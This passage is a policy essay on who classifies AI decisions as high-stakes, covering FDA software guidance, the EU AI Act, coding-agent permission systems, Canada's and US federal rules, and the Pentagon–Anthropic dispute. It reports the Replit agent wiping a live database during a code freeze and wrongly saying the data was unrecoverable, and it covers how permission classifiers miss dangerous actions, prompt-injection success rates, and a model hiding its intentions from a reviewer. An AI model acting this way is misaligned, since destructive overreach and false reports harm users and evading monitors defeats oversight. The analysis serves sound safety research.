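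Under the Cures Act, a product can go on sale without a regulator examining it first because a human reviewer is involved. The EU takes nearly the opposite approach in its Annex III list, where adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had called too strict.

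The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said that software had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion. The law firm Covington notes that developers seemed to need a list even when only one treatment made sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For instance, software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

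This is weaker than an exemption. The FDA did not change its reading of the law, so it can still treat such software as a device, and it could reverse its policy by revising the guidance again.

A list of poor alternatives added to satisfy the regulator would not have helped doctors much. But a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking, and the FDA did not explain how makers should establish that only one option is appropriate. Often the software itself will have ruled out the others. If it does this by mistake, the doctor sees no alternatives when they would help most.

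The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note from a law firm that advises technology companies, a risk score no longer disqualifies software from this leniency under the guidance. Software can predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble from smoking history, weight, blood pressure and a blood test without being regulated as a device, but the FDA will regulate it if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

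The agency kept its policy on urgent decisions but moved most of the reasoning from the third criterion to the fourth. It says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared.

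The FDA does not define "time-critical". In its examples, it treats a 24-hour prediction of heart trouble as time-critical, but not a 90-day prediction of death after a lung transplant. Makers of a seven-day prediction can't tell from these examples how the FDA would classify it.

Covington also points out that the guidance does not address how AI products can meet the criteria, although the FDA presented it as focused on AI. This is a serious gap for chatbots that advise clinicians. A language model can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong recommendation, and the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the recommendation, so a doctor who reviews the explanation has not necessarily reviewed the recommendation's basis.

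### A sepsis alert under the three schemes

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and delayed treatment can be fatal. Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that checks patients' records and alerts a nurse when a patient shows early signs of sepsis. It also sells a planning tool that estimates, a week before an operation, how likely a patient is to develop sepsis in the following 90 days. This tool uses only ordinary medical records and shows the surgeon the studies behind its estimate.

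| Scheme | Alert to a nurse | Estimate before surgery |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A device, probably class II | Probably no enforcement of device rules |
| IMDRF grid | Category III, or IV if staff treat on the alert | Category II or III |
| EU Rule 11 | Class IIb or III | At least class IIa |
| Consequence under the AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

In the US, the alert is clearly a device, because the FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of one. Such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. If it also analysed hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, it would fail the first criterion too, since the FDA counts those readings as a pattern. In 2024 the FDA put the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which predicts and diagnoses sepsis, in class II, so a similar alert would probably go there.

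On the international grid, the situation is critical, and the alert counts as driving clinical management because it picks up early signs of a disease. That puts it in category III. If the hospital's nurses start treatment as soon as the alert sounds, the output is closer to a diagnosis, which puts it in category IV. The same software could therefore fall into either category, depending on how its maker expects hospitals to use it.

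The software's EU class is uncertain for a similar reason. A decision based on a missed or false alert could lead to death, which points to class III under the text of Rule 11. The guidance points to class IIb if the alert only drives the decision. Under COCIR's proposal, the software would be in class IIa as long as a professional oversaw it.

A surgeon would review the pre-surgery estimate in both the United States and the EU, but the two schemes could regulate it very differently. The estimate closely resembles the FDA's lung transplant example, so the company could probably sell it in the United States without FDA review. In the EU, a notified body would have to assess it, and from August 2028 it would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

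None of these classifications requires the nurse to confirm an alert or the surgeon to approve an estimate. A hospital could let the alert order a blood test automatically if the maker had designed and tested it for that use. Another hospital could have so many other alarms that nurses ignored the alert.

### Whether a chance to review leads to review

The Cures Act exempts software that is "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review. This criterion depends on the maker's intention and the information on the screen, so a product can meet it even if no doctor ever opens the page that lists its sources.

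There is still a good argument for the exemption. Doctors have long used textbooks, treatment guidelines and tables of drug interactions that no device regulator approved, and software that brings up the right page serves much the same purpose. If every update to such software needed FDA review, doctors might work from older information. A professional who can see the source and has time to read it is also better protected than one who sees only a score.

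Industry critics think the FDA is too strict about urgency. The four criteria do not mention time, and Cooley notes that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice. Cooley adds that the FDA cites a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern about automation bias.

One aviation article is weak support for a medical rule, but the FDA could have cited much better evidence. The studies of radiologists and dermatologists described earlier found that physicians often gave up correct judgements when an AI system was wrong. Doctors make quick decisions every day, but that doesn't show they can check how software reached its result as quickly. An emergency doctor may recognise sepsis within a minute and still need ten to work out why the software gave a different answer. The FDA's policy still allows urgent software, but somebody other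 than the maker has to look at the evidence first.

The same studies suggest that the FDA is too optimistic about decisions that are not urgent. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues could check the AI system's sources, which is close to the review described in the fourth criterion. If doctors in a clinic deferred to the AI as often as those physicians did, they would make about 354 wrong decisions in every 1,000 cases where the AI was wrong and they would have been right alone. Doctors might be more careful with real patients than with quiz questions, but a full waiting room could make them less careful.

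Doctors can lack the time to check recommendations even when there is no emergency. If a doctor receives 40 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to check the basis of each, checking them all takes two hours. The FDA's advice to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload should reduce that time, but it cannot ensure that a busy doctor reads the information.

The FDA could measure how well review works by asking makers to put some wrong recommendations in a test and count how many the intended users reject. At present it says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to see whether they meet the fourth criterion. A test with wrong recommendations would probably not be worth running for a drug-interaction table. It would be a reasonable condition for leaving software that ranks chemotherapy drugs outside device law, because a wrong choice can do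 irreversible harm and no regulator has checked the ranking.

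## Boundaries drawn action by action: permissions in coding agents

A coding agent's permission system has to classify each action separately while the agent is working, and one session can include hundreds of actions. A medical device, by contrast, is classified before sale and normally keeps its class until the maker changes the product.

The agent works in a loop. A developer types a request, and the language model outputs a tool call, such as reading a file, editing one or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The program around the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Unless restricted, the commands run with the developer's access, which may include live company systems and customer data.

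Someone who sees only the text of a command can't always tell what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and then rebuilds the program. What `make clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. In one of their two example projects it deletes only build files, but in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history.

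### Four layers

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a command can do, whoever approved it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, commands on a developer's own machine can by default write only to the project and temporary folders, and they cannot reach the network. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but it is off by default and covers shell commands, not the agent's file-editing tools. A sandbox spares people from having to judge each command. But a sandboxed agent can still delete the project it is working on, because the sandbox does not separate wanted deletions from unwanted ones.

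Permission rules add finer control. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require it to ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A company that denies every command beginning with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, therefore can't allow one harmless `aws` command that lists files. The rules match the text of a command, so they can miss a command that runs the same program but is written differently. Anthropic recommends using the sandbox for limits that must hold.

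The permission mode determines what happens to actions that no rule settles. Manual mode prompts the user about most of them, and auto mode sends them to the permission classifier. A mode for unattended jobs blocks any action that would need a prompt. Bypass mode runs nearly everything unchecked, though deny rules normally still apply.

Administrators can set limits that override developers' own settings. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that a company can turn off bypass mode on its developers' machines and make Claude Code ignore permission rules the developers wrote. OpenAI sets similar limits for its own staff. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox and blocks network destinations that the company doesn't want it to reach.

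### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent made by the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin later restored it. Lemkin described the episode publicly, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible.

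The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and no enforced rule stopped the agent's commands from reaching the live database. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and treats instructions like "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block an action. But Anthropic warns that when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, it may drop the message that set the limit. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

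### Claude Code and Codex compared

Both products let a person or an AI model review actions, but they differ in which actions are reviewed. Claude Code's auto mode reviews most shell commands, even those that affect only the project. Codex reviews actions that would leave the sandbox, along with some calls to outside apps. The table gives the standard behaviour of each mode, and the Codex entries are as of mid-2026.

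| | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, standard approvals | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Reading project files; read-only commands; actions that match an allow rule | The same, plus most edits inside the project | Reading, editing and running commands inside the sandbox | The same as standard approvals |
| An AI model reviews | Nothing | Most other commands and network requests | Nothing | Most requests that would otherwise prompt the user |
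| Prompts the user | Most edits, commands and network requests | Actions that match an ask rule; some dangerous deletions; actions after repeated blocks | Edits outside the project; network access; destructive calls to outside apps | Permission to control desktop apps |
| Refused | Actions that match a deny rule | The same, plus whatever the classifier blocks | Destinations that the network policy denies | The same, plus whatever the reviewer rejects |
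| Who can change it | The user, within the administrator's limits | The user, within the administrator's limits | The user, within the administrator's limits | The user, within the administrator's limits |

GitHub's Copilot CLI also relies on permission prompts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, both Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer.

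OpenAI recommends the standard Codex setting for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders. This makes sense because version control keeps earlier copies of files, which makes a bad edit much easier to undo.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how few decisions Codex's Auto-review leaves to people. Of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Under standard approvals, each of the other 720 would have prompted the user. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after three.

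### One command in auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes waiting for colleagues to review. The agent decides to rewrite the history of those changes and overwrite the copy on the server with a force push, which can destroy other people's work. In auto mode, the command goes through these steps:

1. *Rules.* A matching deny rule would block the command, an ask rule would prompt the developer, and a narrow allow rule would normally let it run. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier. In this case no rule matches.
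2. *Routine actions.* Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without further review. A force push is neither.
3. *The classifier.* This model looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Force pushes are on its list of things to block. It makes an exception if the developer specifically asked for the action, as in "force-push this branch", but "clean up the PR" is too vague.
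4. *The block.* The agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to finish the task.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the developer instead. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves an action. These prompts are rare, which should help people to read them, but a developer who left the agent running for three hours may no longer remember what it was doing. In an unattended run, there is nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

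The classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or, in most cases, the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's explanations could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that command results could include hostile text from a web page that influences it directly. Leaving these out also removes some useful context. If the developer writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular one, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

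A developer can lift most blocks by asking for the exact action, but neither a request nor an allow exception in the classifier's settings overrides a hard denial. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside site, and Anthropic lets organisations add others. Someone who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so a person makes the decision instead of the classifier. To block the agent outside auto mode as well, an administrator needs a deny rule.

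### How often the AI reviewers are wrong

Anthropic measured how often an early version of auto mode allowed dangerous actions and how often it blocked safe ones. The test used 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the employee wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the first independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something.

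| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, artificial data exfiltration | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | Not given |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex Auto-review, artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | At most about 0.9% |

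The 17% is nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The force push in the example above could get through this way.

Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter. Its first stage quickly allows or flags each action, and a slower second stage checks only the flagged ones. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% of ordinary actions but let more dangerous actions through.

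Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 safe ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable when the agent just tries another route. If every block prompted a person instead, most prompts would be false alarms, and the person would soon learn to approve them.

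Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because they tested a different kind of work. More than a third of the actions in their test were edits inside the project, which never go through the classifier. Anthropic has also updated the classifier's model since the test in April 2026. Still, vague requests are common, and asking the developer a question would help most with those. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask, so the developer may not get a chance to explain what they meant.

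The Codex figure for safe actions comes from requests that users had approved. The AI reviewer also approved 99.1% of them. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous requests that users should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee and note that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models even in bypass mode, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Auto-review made a larger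 measurable difference, since 19.03% of the attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the comparison between the two companies may not hold for current versions.

### What the flagged sessions can show

These tests used prepared attacks or small samples, but the comparison of flagged sessions (6.3% with serious unrequested harm under manual approval, 2.4% in auto mode) comes from the everyday work of customers who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic found the gap at every level of severity it tested.

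The published percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic did not publish how many sessions each mode had in total or what share of them its safety systems flagged. Auto mode could therefore have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 4,000 in auto mode. The published percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 96 harmful auto mode sessions.

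There is no evidence that the flags were that uneven, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is some independent evidence that auto mode stops more danger than people do. The comparison of flagged sessions adds little to that, because the lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions in auto mode could mean either that the classifier prevented harm or that the systems flagged more harmless sessions.

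Anthropic could get a much better answer by randomly choosing which new users start in auto mode, then comparing serious harm between the two groups across all sessions, flagged or not. Changing a default in stages offers a good opportunity to do this.

### Whether the action is the right unit

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, so it is unclear whether people should be reviewing single actions at all. In plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan and review each edit, accept it and hand the work to auto mode, or ask for changes.

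A developer asked to approve a plan usually knows whether they want the result, but judging a command requires working out what it will do on their computer, which may take several minutes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts, in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files, and some involved both. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

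Researchers could measure how often people catch a dangerous step in a plan by repeating Anthropic's tester experiment with such a step planted. The 39% does not measure this. If people caught half of the planted steps, there would be a strong case for moving human sign-off from commands to plans.

However, a plan can seem sensible and still cause damage. "Remove the build files and recompile" seems sensible in both of the projects Wu and colleagues describe, but in one of them it destroys the source code. Their system, Caper, therefore judges each command by its effects. It runs the command in an isolated copy of the project without network access and records what changed. A separate AI model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the changes go beyond the request, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

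They tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode's own classifier, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced it with Caper and kept the same agent and reviewing model, the share fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The reviewing model came from OpenAI, so the 62.7% doesn't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier model. But the contrast suggests that showing a reviewer what a command does matters more than giving it stricter instructions.

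Emails, payments and changes to somebody else's server can't be undone after a trial run, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network. They also recommend human review for high-stakes actions. Some experienced users already divide the work in much the same way. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers on behalf of Anthropic, which chose companies that like the product. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews what the agent writes about colleagues' work before it goes out. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

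Users can also supervise an agent without approving its actions one at a time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time. It is much better suited to a long refactoring job, where the user can undo a bad edit ten minutes later, than to a command that deletes a live database in a second.

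## Who has the power to classify

Legislators, regulators and senior officials write most of the rules on which AI decisions count as high stakes, but they seldom apply them to individual cases. The organisation that makes or uses the system usually does that, at least at first. For example, a software company classifies its own recruitment tool under the AI Act, and a weapons programme documents its own reasons for skipping senior review. In a coding agent, the user's settings or a classifier determines which actions need approval.

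Canada and the United States both have rules for the use of AI in officials' decisions about the public. In Canada, a department's answers to a questionnaire determine whether a person must make the final decision. In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 lets agencies decide which of their own uses of AI are "high-impact".

| Regime | Writes the boundary | Applies it first | Grants exceptions | Can challenge the result | Bears the cost of a missed danger |
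|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council; the Commission can amend the list | The maker | The maker claims the Article 6(3) exception itself | National authorities | Applicants, borrowers, claimants |
| Pentagon directive | The Pentagon | The service or agency developing the weapon | The deputy secretary, by waiving senior review | Senior officials; Congress gets notice of waivers but no veto | Civilians and soldiers |
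| Medical devices | Legislators, with guidance from regulators | The maker | In the US, the FDA, by choosing not to enforce a rule | The FDA, or a notified body in the EU | Patients |
| Coding agents | The vendor, administrators and users | Permission rules or a classifier | The user, within the administrator's limits | The user or administrator | The user, the employer and its customers |
| Canada's directive | The Treasury Board | The department using the system | Laws or cabinet orders that exclude an institution | The Treasury Board's staff | People who deal with the department |
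| M-25-21 | The budget office | The agency using the system | The agency's chief AI officer | The chief AI officer; the budget office can ask for reasons | People who deal with the agency |

Self-classification has a practical advantage because makers and agencies know their systems best, but it makes some errors much harder to find than others. A maker that puts a harmless product in the strict class has every reason to reconsider, because it pays for the extra work. If it puts a dangerous product in the lenient class, it saves money, and the applicants the product rejects will probably never learn how the maker classified it. Lenient mistakes can therefore build up even if everyone is honest.

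### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people or businesses. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes as mandatory for federal institutions.

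This links risk to human sign-off much more directly than the AI Act does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by leaving an officer in charge.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version of the questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of those points, questions about effects on matters such as rights, health and income for up to 52, and the type of decision for up to 8. The other 54 come from questions about the project, the system and the algorithm. A system reaches level III at 51% of the total.

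A system that got the maximum score for its effects and for the type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which would put it at level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but severe effects on people are not enough by themselves to require a human decision. The department would have to give the system about 26 more points elsewhere.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department does to reduce the risk. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. A project with 90 risk points (53%) would normally be at level III, but the deduction would lower it to 76.5 points (45%) and level II, where the law no longer requires a person to decide. Audit trails and privacy protections may well make the system safer, but they don't give a refused applicant a person who can listen to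 an unusual case.

The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, it means that a department that has not investigated a danger can end up with a lower score than one that has.

The senior official responsible for the programme completes the assessment, so here too the department classifies its own system. But Canada has better checks than most regimes. The department must publish the assessment, repeat it before the system goes live, and update it when the system's functions change. Under the 2023 text of the directive, which the government has since revised, outside experts had to review any system above level I. The head of the department had to approve a level III system, and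 the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a level IV one. Levels I and II needed no such approval, which gave officials another reason to prefer a low score.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the revision, would have had the experts review the assessment as well as the system. That would address the main weakness of self-classification, provided the experts had time to question individual answers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

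### The American "high-impact" label

The Executive Office of the President issued memorandum M-25-21 in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, and deciding who gets federal loans or benefits. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

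An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact has to give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons. The chief AI officer can overturn that determination at any time. The budget office gets the determination only if it asks, although agencies are supposed to publish a summary.

As with the EU's list, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But human involvement can still affect the classification, because it depends on whether the software's output is the "principal basis" for the decision. An agency can say that its officer's judgement is the principal basis and that the software only informs it, even if the officer agrees with the software nearly every time.

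For a high-impact use, the agency has to test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk of the use as a whole. The memorandum requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suited to the use, but it does not require human sign-off on each decision.

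The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. These terms are stricter than the Pentagon's, which allow a waiver of senior review to last indefinitely.

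Agencies rarely use waivers, perhaps because it is easier to determine that a use of AI is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 12%, roughly 430, as high-impact. They determined that another 110 were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are. Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the figures, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks that asking whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process would be a much easier test.

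Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact uses or stop using them. Around that date, the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Energy Department removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some of these changes were probably right, since an office assistant that drafts emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision or action. But an agency that relabels its own system just as the requirements take effect needs to give a convincing reason.

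The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers FedScoop found. The waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, but the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement should not have applied. An agency that wants to avoid all the duties is better off determining that a tool is not high-impact, because a determination, unlike a waiver, needs no yearly renewal.

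### Legislators and regulators

The democratic case for the EU's list is that deciding which harms matter most is a moral choice, so people whom voters can remove should make it. The same argument applies to any boundary between high-stakes decisions and the rest. If it is right, legislators should set the boundary. It doesn't follow that they should also classify each product, and no parliament could do that for thousands of products.

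Legislators can set the criteria and leave others to update the details, as the EU did when it allowed the Commission to amend the list of high-risk uses. This is one answer to the usual objection that legislators are too slow. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date six months after officials write it. But the more legislators leave open, the less they decide which uses count as high stakes. The two defence bills that congressional committees approved in June 2026 differ partly in how much they leave open. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill lists features that autonomous weapons must have, while the House committee's bill is more deferential to the Pentagon and mostly requires it to update its own directive.

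An expert regulator can fill in those details. The argument for giving it the power to classify assumes that judging a product's danger takes training and evidence that legislators lack, and that the regulator gains nothing from a lenient classification. Both assumptions hold fairly well for the FDA, but the second fails for the agencies that apply M-25-21, because they want to use the systems they are classifying.

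Critics of regulators object that unelected officials can move a boundary without a vote. The FDA did something close to this in January 2026, when it stopped enforcing device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation. The reply is that a legislature can overrule a regulator and courts can review its decisions, at least when it publishes its reasons. A harder problem is that people blame regulators much more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, because the patients whom the delayed product would have helped don't know who they are. Regulators therefore have an incentive to be strict, unlike makers, who can save on compliance by being lenient.

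### Makers and users

Makers can argue that they know how their product works and where it fails, and that somebody has to classify it before there is a finished product for a regulator to examine. A system that people can oversee and stop needs a different design from one that they can't, so makers must know the classification early. They also point out that they risk fines if they misclassify a system.

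The first two premises are strong, but the third depends on somebody checking. A regulator could get much of the benefit of self-classification by letting makers decide, publishing their reasons, and examining a random sample. The EU moved partly in the opposite direction with the Digital Omnibus, which stopped requiring makers to publish a summary of why they claim an exemption.

A maker may also know much less than its users about how they will use its product. A developer knows which database is live and which is a copy, and a hospital knows whether its nurses will treat a patient as soon as an alert sounds. Users can argue, too, that they should be free to take the risk because they bear the loss. That is a good argument for a programmer working on a personal project, but it fails for one whose agent can delete customers' records, and it fails completely for a benefits agency, whose mistakes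 harm claimants.

Anthropic has measured how users exercise this power. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were practically equivalent, such as permitting everything that runs through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these users may have been working in isolated environments where little could go wrong, and Anthropic published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. Still, many users probably chose these settings to stop the prompts, not because they had examined the risk and decided that almost no command needed review.

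### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon, which used it, fought openly over who could classify AI decisions as high stakes. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Under Directive 3000.09, the military may develop a fully autonomous weapon if it passes senior review. The contract set a stricter limit on the same kind of weapon, and a private company controlled that limit.

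On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, a news site's 2026 summary of the later court opinion, describes what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

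The designation also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth had announced a much broader restriction, telling contractors in a post quoted by Built In to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, he had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

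The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them decide how the country fights, and voters did not choose Anthropic. If five suppliers each set their own limits, officers would have to follow five sets of limits that Congress never approved, and might have to ask a vendor during a battle whether a drone's targeting counted as "fully autonomous". A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command. If commanders take the blame for a bad strike, they have a good claim to decide which tools they may use. Eastman (2026) adds that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, a commentary sympathetic to Hegseth.

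Anthropic's best reply is that it did not ask for a say in operations. *What the Anthropic Lawsuit Means for the Future of AI in Warfare* quotes a statement in which Amodei said that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". Suppliers often limit what customers may do with a product, and a developer may know better than its customer that a model is not yet reliable enough to choose targets. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it might seem, because US law does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that governs them. Without the contractual limit, the Pentagon alone would decide which of its uses are high stakes.

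The Pentagon's democratic argument is a good reason to turn down a model that comes with conditions, but the Pentagon could have done that by ending the contract and buying from another supplier. To exclude Claude from contractors' work, it also had to argue that a supplier that objects to some missions might interfere with the model once the military depends on it. The judges disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's refusal was evidence of that danger.

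Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two separate legal designations. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one in March, finding that it probably violated the company's rights to due process and free speech (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In August she ruled that designation unlawful. She wrote that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no "articulable basis" to believe that the company would sabotage its model (Fortune, 2026).

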